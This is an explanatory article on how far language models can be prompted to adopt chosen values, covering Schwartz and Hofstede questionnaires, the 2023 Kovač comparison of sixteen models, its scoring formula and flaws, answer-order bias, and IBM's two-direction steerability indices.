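# Perspective controllability: how far language models can be steered to adopt chosen values

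## What it means to steer a language model to a set of values

Perspective controllability is the degree to which a language model expresses the values of a chosen cultural or personal point of view when told to answer from it. Many papers call this property steerability.

A questionnaire published by GESIS, a German social-science institute, includes an item describing a person to whom tradition is important and who follows the customs of their religion or family. Respondents say how much this person resembles them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Suppose a researcher gives this item to a language model twice, telling it first to answer as someone who prizes order and custom, then as someone who lives for novelty and independence. If the model chooses "very much like me" the first time and "not like me" the second, the instructions have changed its answer as the researcher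 intended. If it chooses "somewhat like me" both times, they have failed.

A perspective is the point of view from which a prompt makes a model answer. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "perspective controllability" in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They use "perspective" broadly, to include the point of view of a fictional character, a computer's log file or a program written by thousands of people. A single question reveals little about the values a model expresses, so researchers give it a whole questionnaire and compute a score for each of several values. These scores make up the model's value profile. Its default profile is the one it expresses when nobody has asked for a perspective, but this should not be taken as its true profile. Kovač and colleagues argue that every prompt induces some perspective, and that even the choice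 of language affects the values a model expresses.

### The questionnaires

Researchers have mostly borrowed their measures from psychology. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the theory behind the tradition item. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) traces values to three requirements of human survival: meeting the body's needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. Everyone faces these requirements, so people in all cultures should recognise the values that come from them. His original theory identifies ten such values.

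| Value | What it aims at | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
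| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so security, in the bottom row, is next to power, in the top row, on the circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who works for a promotion can pursue both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Power is opposite universalism because it is hard to dominate people and protect their welfare at the same time. In GESIS's figures for Germany, from the 2012 European Social Survey, power correlates at 0.98 with achievement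 and at −0.20 with universalism.

Researchers can use the circle to check a steered model in a way that a single score doesn't allow. Schwartz points out that anything related to one value tends to relate to all ten in a regular pattern. Religiosity, for example, usually correlates most strongly with tradition, and the correlation declines in both directions around the circle until it reaches hedonism. A model that answers well as a traditional person should therefore also score higher on conformity and lower on hedonism, even if the prompt mentions neither. If only its scores on the tradition items change, the model may only have matched a word in the instruction to the same word in the question.

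Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures the ten values with short descriptions of people, like the one of the person who keeps to custom. It has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. In the 21-item version that GESIS documents, respondents choose one of six answers to rate how much each person is like them. The researcher codes the answers so that 6 means "very much like me" and averages the items for each value. Tradition has two items, one about customs and one about being humble and modest, so ratings of 6 and 4 give a tradition score of 5.

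Some people, however, agree with nearly every portrait. To correct for this, GESIS recommends centring, which means subtracting a respondent's average over all items from each value score. Suppose two respondents both score 5 on tradition, but one averages 4.8 over the whole questionnaire and the other 3.5. Their centred scores are 0.2 and 1.5, so only the second puts tradition well ahead of other values. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that centring discards information, because people who rate all values highly may be more guided by values in general. For controllability, the case for a relative score seems stronger, because a prompt that made a model agree more with everything would raise its raw tradition score without making tradition more of a priority. Kovač and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the values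 a prompt targets with those it doesn't target.

Giving such a questionnaire to a model also requires precautions that are unnecessary with people. Kovač and colleagues presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They repeated the procedure with the answer options shuffled, because their order alone can change which one a model picks.

While Schwartz's values describe individual people, the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede wanted to compare nations. He began by studying IBM employees in 40 countries, and he and later collaborators arrived at six dimensions. Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society accept that power is unequal. Individualism describes societies in which people look after themselves and their immediate families, and its opposite, collectivism, describes those in which people owe lifelong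 loyalty to a group. Masculinity, in Hofstede's usage, is a preference for assertiveness and material success over modesty and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with ambiguous situations. Long-term orientation favours thrift and perseverance over respect for the past and saving face. Indulgence is the freedom to enjoy life, which restrained societies curb.

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) measures each dimension with four questions, and each question has five numbered answers. The score is a weighted sum of two differences:

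score = A × (q₁ − q₂) + B × (q₃ − q₄) + C

Here the q's are the answers, A and B are fixed weights, and C is a constant that moves all scores up or down together. For individualism, both weights are 35. The formula subtracts the rating for personal time from the rating for job security, and the rating for interesting work from the rating for a job one's family respects. A lower rating means greater importance, with 1 meaning "of utmost importance". A respondent who gives personal time a 1, job security a 3, interesting work a 2 and a respected job a 3 scores 35 × 2 + 35 × 1 = 105 before C is added.

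Results from the Values Survey Module (VSM) need more caution than results from the PVQ. Its owner, Geert Hofstede BV, permits its use only for comparing matched samples from two or more societies, and the company's *Values Survey Module* page rules out comparisons between individuals. A model answering under an assigned perspective is neither a national sample nor a matched one. The module also performs poorly on people. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested three of its six scales on 22,863 respondents in 57 countries. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the questions in a scale rise and fall together, was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The study's country scores also correlated only weakly with those published by Hofstede's organisation (0.17 to 0.28). So if a prompt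 about individualism raises a model's VSM individualism score, the prompt has changed the model's answers to four questions, but it would be rash to infer that the model now resembles an individualist country.

Personality traits differ from values because they describe what a person is like rather than what the person thinks is important. The Big Five model sorts them into extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Researchers often measure these with items from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of short statements. "Am the life of the party" counts towards extraversion, and "Don't talk a lot" counts against it. Under the IPIP scoring rules, an answer of "very accurate" earns 5 points on a statement that counts towards a trait and 1 point on a statement that counts against it, and the trait score is the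 sum. The reversed statements prevent a model from getting a high score just by agreeing with everything. The pool's 50-item sample questionnaire has five extraversion statements in each direction, so a model that answered "very accurate" to all ten would score 30, the midpoint between 10 and 50.

### The models and the means of steering them

A base model is trained only to predict text, on a very large body of writing. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. Because many different people produced the writing, the model's output partly follows the spread of opinion in it, as the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good replies (instruction tuning), and then commonly have people compare replies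 and train the model towards the preferred ones (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that such feedback fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Post-training could make a model easier or harder to steer, because it teaches the model to follow requests, including requests to answer as somebody else, but also gives it settled habits that may persist despite such requests.

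Chat models usually receive their input in separate parts. The developer or company that deploys the model normally writes the system message, which contains instructions for the whole conversation. The user message contains what a person types at each turn. A researcher can put the perspective in the system message and only the questionnaire item in the user message, or put both in the user message. Base models and some chat models lack this division, which leaves gaps in comparisons between models. The placement also matters outside research, because it reflects whether a company chose the perspective for its users or users chose it for themselves.

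An induction method is whatever a researcher does to produce a perspective. The main ones are these:

- An instruction names the values outright, either in the second person ("You are a person attributing extremely more importance to high individualism", in one of the prompts of Kovač and colleagues) or in the third.
- A persona describes somebody, such as an elderly farmer in Poland, and leaves the model to fill in the values.
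- Example texts give the model writing or earlier answers by people who hold the perspective, for it to continue in the same vein.
- The language of the prompt can shift the expressed values by itself, even when the question stays the same.
- Further training adjusts the model's internal parameters on texts or answers from the people it should represent.
- Activation steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity while it runs.

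*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that build preferences into a model's parameters from those that take effect when someone uses it. Changing a prompt only requires typing, whereas retraining requires data and computing power, and its effects carry over into every later conversation.

### How much controllability is desirable

Sorensen and colleagues make the best-known case for models that people can steer. They describe three ways one system could accommodate people's differing values. Under Overton pluralism, named for the range of ideas a public finds acceptable, the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a particular population would. Under steerable pluralism, it answers from whichever perspective someone specifies. They define a model M as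 steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes A if, for an input x and an attribute a from A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. An attribute can be a culture, a school of thought or a single value, and a response faithfully reflects an attribute when it is consistent with that attribute or follows from it.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares how models apply the policies of different organisations, takes "faithfully" to mean that the model adopts a policy rather than just copying its outputs. In one domain, models that differed widely in how well their decision process matched the policy reached similar accuracy in their final answers. Questionnaires record only final answers, so a high controllability score doesn't show whether a model has adopted a policy or only copied its outputs.

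The practical argument for steerable pluralism is that a model that can't be steered away from one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many models lean toward male, white, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. Users also want to adapt models to their own ways of writing and thinking.

Researchers who simulate populations need controllability even more, because a simulation is pointless if every simulated person answers with the model's default profile. These researchers use models to try out surveys before paying for human respondents, or to study how a society of simulated people behaves. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes PERSONA, a dataset that attempts to simulate 1,500 users with synthetic personas.

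But the simulators want the right amount of movement, not as much as possible. Real traditionalists differ from one another, and presumably few of them choose "very much like me" for every conservative portrait. A model that does so has moved in the right direction but too far, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) includes the strength of a value in its definition of steerability. Its prompts specify pairs (aᵢ, λᵢ), each a value and the intensity at which the model should express it, and a model counts as steerable if the measured intensity of each value is close to its λᵢ. Under this definition, exaggerating a traditionalist's values counts as a failure of control.

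One reason to limit steering is misuse, since a model that will adopt any perspective will adopt a hateful one. Sorensen and colleagues would disallow some attributes, though they concede that choosing which ones can be subjective or arbitrary. Kovač and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving a model the persona of a famous person made its output more toxic. People who take advice from an assistant also have reason to want it to stay honest in whatever role a prompt assigns it. Kovač and colleagues accept that some applications may need models with fixed values. They interpret Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on explicit written principles, as an attempt to reduce controllability, especially for values that conflict with those principles.

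These positions are closer than they look. Sorensen and colleagues want models that can take on many attributes "within an acceptable range", so the disagreement is largely about what belongs in the set A and who gets to choose from it. A model can also sometimes keep a steady character and still respond to prompts. Kovač and colleagues distinguish the shifts a prompt is meant to cause from unintended ones, and they found unintended shifts in ChatGPT after giving it only a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre. A developer could try to remove the unintended shifts and still let the model follow explicit requests. The positions do conflict over explicit requests, because a model that can write a convincing bigot for a novelist can also write one for a propagandist.

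## The first comparison of sixteen models on three questionnaires

In 2023 Kovač and colleagues measured the controllability of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a range of open models. Newer models have long since overtaken all of them, so the ranking is out of date. The procedure and the formula still matter because their problems recur whenever someone scores a steered model with a questionnaire. An early version of the paper compared five models. The later version reports sixteen, although its results table covers seventeen different models.

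The experiment came out of a disagreement about how to describe a language model. Psychologists design questionnaires on the assumption that a person's values stay much the same from one week to the next, and in several early studies researchers gave these questionnaires to models on the same assumption. Other researchers had compared a model to a population of personalities, or to an actor who picks a part to suit the scene. Kovač and colleagues instead propose a "superposition of perspectives", a phrase they borrow from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. In their view, a model has absorbed many perspectives from texts by many writers, and each prompt brings out one of them. Even unrelated text, such as a game of chess earlier in the conversation, can bring one out.

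The superposition metaphor adds little to the claim that no prompt is neutral. A physicist can calculate from a superposition how likely each outcome is, but the metaphor provides no way to do this for prompts. If no prompt is neutral, it makes little sense to ask which values a model has, and more sense to ask how reliably a prompt brings out the values somebody wants.

### The procedure

The prompts explicitly named their target values. The PVQ had four perspectives, one for each wider group of Schwartz's values, with hedonism counted under openness to change. The VSM had six, one per cultural dimension, and the IPIP had five, one per trait. Every prompt described a person who attached "extremely more importance" to the targeted values.

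Kovač and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt and where it was placed. They either told the model in the second person that it was the person described, or introduced the answers that followed in the third person as that person's answers. The third-person wording turns the questionnaire into a document to continue, so it might suit a base model better. Either wording could go into the system message or the user message, which gave four induction methods. Nine of the models had no system message, so only two of the methods could be used with them.

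Each prompt gave the perspective, followed by a single questionnaire item, its possible answers labelled with letters, and the word "Answer:". The researchers took the permitted letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. They repeated the whole questionnaire with 50 random orderings of the answers, so that "very much like me" might be answer A in one run and answer D in the next. With the 40-item PVQ, four perspectives and 50 orderings, testing one induction method on one model takes 8,000 answers. To save money, the researchers first ran GPT-4 and Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on only ten orderings. They then ran GPT-4's best method on 50 but left Davinci-003 at ten because it had shown little controllability.

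### How the score works

Kovač and colleagues convert every value score to a scale from 0 to 1. For each perspective P they then calculate

C(P) = mean score on the targeted dimensions − mean score on all other dimensions

and the model's controllability C is the average of C(P) over all the perspectives. Suppose a questionnaire measures only three traits and a model gives the following invented scores.

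| Perspective in the prompt | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | C(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 |
| High agreeableness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| High neuroticism | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.50 = 0.30 |

Its controllability is the average of the last column, 0.45. A model that ignores the prompt and scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 every time gets results of 0.15, 0.45 and −0.60 for the three perspectives, which average exactly zero. Any profile that never changes averages zero when each perspective targets a different one of the D dimensions, because each dimension counts once with weight 1 and D − 1 times with weight −1/(D − 1), and these weights sum to zero.

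The cancelling happens only in the average across perspectives. The model that ignored the prompt still got 0.45 for agreeableness because it is agreeable by default, so a result for one perspective can't show whether the prompt had any effect. The prompts also asked only for high scores, so C would not show whether a model was easy to push towards power but hard to push away from it.

On the PVQ the zero is only approximate, because the four groups contain three, two, three and two values. Benevolence belongs to a group of two. It counts with weight 1/2 when the prompt targets self-transcendence, −1/8 when the prompt targets self-enhancement, and −1/7 under each of the other two perspectives, which leaves about +0.09. Tradition, in a group of three, ends up at about −0.06. After averaging over the four perspectives, a model that ignores the prompt scores

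C = 5/56 × (m₂ − m₃)

where m₂ is its mean score on power, achievement, universalism and benevolence, and m₃ is its mean on the other six values. If these are 0.7 and 0.5, the model scores 0.018 without having moved at all. The largest possible error is 0.089, for a model that gives full marks to those four values and none to the rest. The flaw is harmless when the scores are around 0.5, but it is a reason not to read anything into differences of one or two hundredths near the bottom of the table.

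A bigger problem is that a model can reach the maximum score of 1 only by giving the targeted values the highest possible rating and every other value the lowest. No believable person answers like that, because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise together. A more believable person might give power and achievement a 1, with scores falling evenly around the circle: 0.75 for hedonism and security, 0.5 for stimulation and conformity, 0.25 for self-direction and tradition, and 0 for universalism and benevolence. The eight values outside the target average 0.375, so C(P) is 0.625. The same even slope gives 0.571 when the target is a group of three, and a model that answered all four perspectives this way would score about 0.60. Another model could score higher only by ignoring how the values are related.

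Changes in people's values do not follow an even slope around the circle. Kovač and colleagues cite an experiment in which adolescents watched a 33-minute film meant to raise self-direction and universalism and to lower conformity and security. Universalism rose by 0.40 standard deviations and self-direction by 0.10. The film did not target benevolence, stimulation or hedonism, which are next to those two values or close to them, but they rose by 0.10 to 0.13. Tradition also rose, by 0.23, which the circle would not predict. Even so, several values changed together, whereas a perfect score would require them to change one at a time.

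The VSM has a low practical ceiling for a different reason. Its scores are differences between answers, so a respondent who rates everything alike lands in the middle of the scale. If the 0-to-1 scale runs from the lowest possible score, −280, to the highest, 280, the earlier respondent who scores 105 for individualism by putting personal time and interesting work first is at 0.69. With the other five dimensions at 0.5, C(P) would be only 0.19. For a higher C(P), the model would have to rate job security as nearly worthless, which many individualists would not do. A C(P) of 0.2 on the VSM is therefore not evidence of weaker steering than a C(P) of 0.5 on the PVQ.

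### The results

The table gives each model's highest score on each questionnaire, whichever induction method produced it.

| Model | PVQ | VSM | IPIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA-65B, instruction-tuned by Upstage | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
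| Llama-2-70B, instruction-tuned by Upstage | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| OpenAssistant, 30 billion parameters | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5-instruct | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| LLaMA-65B, base model | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Davinci-003 (ten orderings) | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| StableVicuna, 13 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The other six models (StableLM, two versions of RedPajama, and OpenAI's Curie, Babbage and Ada) all scored below 0.02 on every questionnaire.

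GPT-3.5's statistically significant lead over GPT-4 on the PVQ doesn't make it the better mimic. The even slope scores 0.60, which is lower than GPT-3.5's 0.68 and higher than GPT-4's 0.52. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 exaggerated, because the slope is invented and the prompt asked for extreme priorities. Calling either model more faithful would require comparing its whole value profile with human ones, and the formula reduces each profile to two averages. The tests also treat the 50 answer orderings the way a human study treats participants, so a significant gap should persist if the answers are shuffled again, but might not if the prompt is reworded.

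On the other two questionnaires, no model scored significantly higher than all the others. Upstage's version of LLaMA-65B scored highest on the VSM, but not significantly higher than GPT-4 or Upstage's other model. The June version of GPT-3.5 scored highest on the IPIP, but not significantly higher than the March version, GPT-4 or either Upstage model.

Zephyr, a small model, had unusual results. It scored slightly above GPT-4 on the PVQ, though the researchers did not test that difference. On the VSM, it scored less than half as much as GPT-4. The VSM's low ceiling can't explain this, because it applied to both models. One possible explanation is that the VSM requires more inference. A PVQ item about power more or less restates the value in everyday language, whereas a model told to value individualism has to work out that the VSM's questions about job security and family respect measure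 it. A small model might be able to match an item to a named value but not make that inference. Nobody has shown this, but it fits the worry that naming the values in the prompt makes the PVQ too easy.

A smaller trial by Kovač and colleagues addresses that worry. They gave GPT-3.5 no values and told it only that it was a character from *The Lord of the Rings*. As Sauron, the villain, it scored high on power and achievement and low on benevolence and universalism. As Gandalf or Frodo it showed the reverse pattern, and as Pippin, a hobbit who likes food and drink, it also scored high on hedonism. Since the prompt contained no value words to match, the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the characters. The trial used one model and one fixed order of answers, and these characters are among the most discussed in fiction, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 could do the same for an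 ordinary person.

Size alone explains little in these results. The base model LLaMA-65B scored 0.09 on the PVQ, while the same model after Upstage's instruction tuning scored 0.52, and its VSM and IPIP scores more than tripled. Instruction tuning probably made existing perspectives reachable by instruction rather than adding new ones, since the base model had already been trained on the work of a great many writers. That is awkward for the metaphor, which doesn't distinguish between containing many perspectives and producing the one somebody asks for.

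Kovač and colleagues highlight the high scores of GPT models trained with human feedback. But OpenAssistant and StableVicuna were also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they scored only 0.20 and 0.07 on the PVQ, so this kind of training did not guarantee a high score. Later experiments separate the stages of training more cleanly.

### Second or third person, system or user message

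No induction method was best in every case. Among the models that scored well, the better wording depended on the questionnaire. On the PVQ, the second person worked better than the third for both versions of GPT-3.5, both Upstage models and Zephyr, whether the instruction was in the system message or the user message. GPT-4 was the exception. On the IPIP, the third person usually worked better. Switching from the second to the third person in the system message raised Zephyr's score from 0.16 to 0.24.

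These choices matter as much as the choice of model. The June version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.68 on the PVQ with a second-person system message and 0.45 with a third-person user message. That 0.23 gap is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The June version scored higher than GPT-4 whenever both had the same prompt, but a researcher who gave them different prompts could have concluded that GPT-4 was more controllable.

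The search for the best method was also noisy. With ten orderings, the March version of GPT-3.5 did best on the PVQ with a user message, by 0.626 to 0.621. With 50 orderings, it did best with a system message, by 0.681 to 0.640. Kovač and colleagues chose GPT-4's method using ten orderings, so they may have missed a slightly better one.

They also varied the strength of the instruction. With GPT-3.5 on the PVQ, "slightly more" importance gave a score of 0.49, "more" gave 0.63 and "extremely more" gave 0.68. The scores rise with the strength of the wording, which is some evidence that the model responded to the adverb as well as the name of the value. But the mildest wording produced over 70% of the effect of the strongest, so a user who wanted a slight preference would have got a strong one.

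### Fixed values or a failed test

A score near zero could mean that a model has values that no prompt will shift, or that it can't take a multiple-choice test. Judging by the shuffled answers, the second explanation is much better for most of the models at the bottom of the table.

Because the answers change places from run to run, a model that always picks answer A is equally likely to score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 for any value on the PVQ. The variance of those six numbers is 0.117. A model with firm values would choose the same answer wherever it appeared, so its variance would be close to zero. Kovač and colleagues report variances of about 0.117 for the instruction-tuned RedPajama, 0.114 for Ada and 0.104 for Curie, compared with 0.006 for the June version of GPT-3.5 under its best method. The first three evidently chose letters with little regard to what the letters stood for. Kovač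 and colleagues acknowledge that highly uncontrollable models can "completely fail at the task".

The same test does not work on the other questionnaires, where a low variance may mean only that the errors cancelled out. VSM scores are calculated by subtracting one answer from another, so a model that always picks A tends to get the middle score in every run. The IPIP's reversed statements have a similar effect. This would explain why RedPajama's variance, which was very high on the PVQ, fell as low as 0.001 on the VSM and to zero on the IPIP.

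Independent work on multiple-choice questions supports this reading. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) tested whether models can link a letter to the answer it labels. In one example, GPT-3 chose A when A was pizza, and chose A again after the researchers moved French beans to that position. The researchers also gave several models four-answer science questions, with the answers in every possible order, and measured how often each model chose its most frequent answer. The instruction-tuned Curie, from the same series as the Curie in the comparison of sixteen models, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the instruction-tuned Davinci kept to its answer far more reliably.

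Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in opinion-style surveys. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey. The models tended to choose the answer labelled A, and this tendency was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. When they averaged over all answer orders, the base models' responses were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the model's size. A model that filled in a values questionnaire this way would score near the middle of the scale on every value and have a controllability of about zero.

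Kovač and colleagues took the most probable permitted letter as each model's answer, so even a model that had not understood the task received a value profile. This may have hidden some failures to understand the task. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave the same rating tasks to people and models, and let the models write their own replies. Base models gave far more invalid answers than instruction-tuned ones, often by listing several options or ignoring the format.

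Two models, LLaMA-65B and Davinci-003, do not fit the explanation so well. Under the third-person prompt, LLaMA-65B had the same PVQ variance as GPT-3.5's June version, 0.015, yet its controllability was only 0.06. Its answers were steady and hardly responded to the instruction, which could mean that it had fixed values or that it chose "somewhat like me" for every item. Davinci-003 scored 0.07, although Robinson and colleagues had found that a Davinci model of the same instruction-tuned line handled lettered answers well. A simple control would have helped with both models. The prompt would describe a person and then ask, in the same format, which answer that person would give to a question with an obvious answer. A model that passed this control and still scored near zero on the PVQ would be a real candidate for fixed values.

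Answer order still affects newer experiments. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave personas to a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, and found that reversing the answer scale shifted its average answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is as large as GPT-3.5's entire score on the VSM. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a strong position bias even in GPT-6 Luna, a far more recent model. One way to reduce the difficulty is to stop using letters to label the answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) requires the model to reply with the exact words of an answer, such as "Like me", and presents the options in two opposite orders. Order effects still have to be averaged out, but the model no longer has to connect a letter with a phrase.

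### GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

Kovač and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in March and June 2023. The table shows how much each score changed from the March version to the June version.

| Induction method | PVQ | VSM | IPIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message, second person | −0.001 | +0.070 | +0.002 |
| System message, third person | +0.063 | +0.049 | +0.066 |
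| User message, second person | −0.088 | −0.009 | −0.115 |
| User message, third person | −0.114 | +0.013 | −0.011 |

On average the system message gained about 0.04 and the user message lost about 0.05. Kovač and colleagues suggest that further training with human feedback may have moved controllability from the user message to the system message. If so, some control passed from the people typing to the companies deploying the model, since those companies usually write the system message. (In its 2024 description of message roles, OpenAI (2024) replaced the name "system" with "developer".)

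Judging by OpenAI's own statements, the system-message gains are very likely real, and OpenAI intended them. In *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the release note for the June version, it promised "more reliable steerability via the system message". In *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, it warns developers that the March version gives less weight to system messages and advises them to put important instructions in the user message. OpenAI announced no loss of control through the user message, which is the other half of the pattern.

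The evidence that human feedback caused the gains is much weaker. Extra training on system messages is a more specific explanation, and it was available at the time. In *System message*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the company as saying that it had so far trained its models on only a few system messages and would soon make the models easier to steer with system messages. Another thread, *The role of system prompts*, quotes a similar promise from the documentation. Such training would produce the gains whether OpenAI used human feedback or ordinary instruction tuning. OpenAI had also trained the June version to call external software functions, and any of these changes could have affected how it treated the user message.

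*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 changed over the same months. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June versions through the user message, without assigning any perspective. The June version gave a different answer to 27% of them. Asking the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers in March and 7.0% in June, so chance can't account for the difference. The model's default answers had changed, but this doesn't show how well a prompt could steer them. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions, but they saw no consistent change in GPT-3.5. A general decline in following instructions is therefore a poor explanation for the lower user-message scores.

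*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises studies of this kind, including that of Chen and colleagues, for observing models only from outside and never stating how small a change they can detect. The same criticism applies to this comparison. Kovač and colleagues tested for significance only between models under their best methods, and found no significant difference between the March and June versions on the PVQ or the IPIP. They did not test the separate system-message and user-message changes on which their explanation depends. The largest of these changes, around 0.11, probably exceed the noise, but the gains of 0.05 to 0.07 are about the size of the change from using 50 orderings of the answers instead of ten.

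A proper test of the explanation would compare the same model before and after training with human feedback, with everything else unchanged. Outsiders had no such pair of models for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI committed to keeping the March version available only until June 2024.

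## The IBM benchmark of shifts from a model's default

The first comparison used only prompts meant to strengthen a value. A model that already scores near the top of a scale has little room to rise, though it may still be easy to push down. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, scores 0.98 out of 1 for agreeableness without steering, so even a perfect prompt could add only about 0.02.

A model might not move when steered because its default leaves little room to do so, or steering may have little effect even where there is room. To separate these two reasons when measuring controllability, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues at IBM steer each model in both directions and compare the results with its default in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024).

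### From principles to a distribution

The benchmark's statements come from a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, which has 500 short first-person statements for each end of 133 dimensions. Miehling and colleagues kept the 70 dimensions that had at least 300 confidently labelled statements at each end, then cut these to 32 to reduce computation. The 32 include the Big Five personality traits except neuroticism, political views, ethical theories, attitudes to risk, and wishes an AI might have, such as not having its memory erased.

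To steer a model towards conscientiousness, the researchers put "You abide by the following principles:" in the system message, followed by one or more statements such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean." To steer it the other way, they list statements from the opposite end of the dimension. In the user message, they give a different statement on the same dimension and ask whether the model would say it. They count as its answer whichever of "yes" and "no" the model assigns the higher probability. The questions use statements from both ends, so a model that always answers yes scores about 0.5 with or without the principles.

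This way of reading answers takes little compute but is coarse. A principle that raises the probability of "yes" from 51% to 99% leaves the score unchanged, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The researchers also tried having models write their answers in a fixed format, but many models followed the format much less reliably once the system message contained principles.

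Each answer adds 2(c − 0.5) to one of two totals, for or against the trait, where c is the dataset's confidence in the statement's label. Agreeing with "I am cold and aloof" counts against agreeableness with a confidence of 0.976, so answering "no" adds 0.95 to the total for agreeableness. The two totals define a beta distribution, a curve over the scale from 0 to 1 whose average is roughly the share of answers in favour of the trait. The curve narrows as answers accumulate.

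### An index for each direction

Miehling and colleagues compare two such curves using the Wasserstein distance. If each curve is a heap of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. When the two curves have the same total weight of answers, the usual form of this distance is the gap between their averages.

The top and bottom of the scale are the curves a model would produce if it gave every answer in one direction. With D for distance, the indices are

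index up = [D(default, top) − D(steered up, top)] / D(top, bottom)

index down = [D(default, bottom) − D(steered down, bottom)] / D(top, bottom)

Suppose a model's default score for risk-seeking is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One prompt raises it to 0.9, and another, also starting from the default, lowers it to 0.3. The upward index is (0.3 − 0.1)/1 = 0.2 and the downward index is (0.7 − 0.3)/1 = 0.4.

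The model had more room to move down than up, so the downward push may not be twice as effective as the upward one, even though it looks that way. The highest possible score was 0.7 downwards and 0.3 upwards. Miehling and colleagues describe the indices as relative to the model's "steering capacity", meaning the distance from its default to the end of the scale. Their formula, however, subtracts the default and divides by the whole range, so the default still limits how high a score can be.

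Two other ways of scoring the same shifts give different results. One divides each shift by the largest shift possible in that direction. The other measures shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to that of its opposite.

| Score | Up, 0.7 to 0.9 | Down, 0.7 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole range (IBM's index) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share of the available room | 0.67 | 0.57 |
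| Change in log-odds | 1.35 | 1.69 |

Dividing by the available room reverses the order, but the result is unreliable when a model's default is near either end of the scale. Llama-3-8B has a default of 0.99 for politically liberal views, so one changed answer could decide whether it had used all of its remaining room or none. This is a fair reason to divide by the whole range instead, as long as readers don't mistake a low upward index for resistance to steering.

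The two IBM indices are more informative together. Their sum is 0.6, the distance between the two steered scores, 0.9 and 0.3. The default cancels out of this sum, as it does in the average across perspectives that Kovač and colleagues use, and affects only how the sum is split between the two directions.

### Six small models

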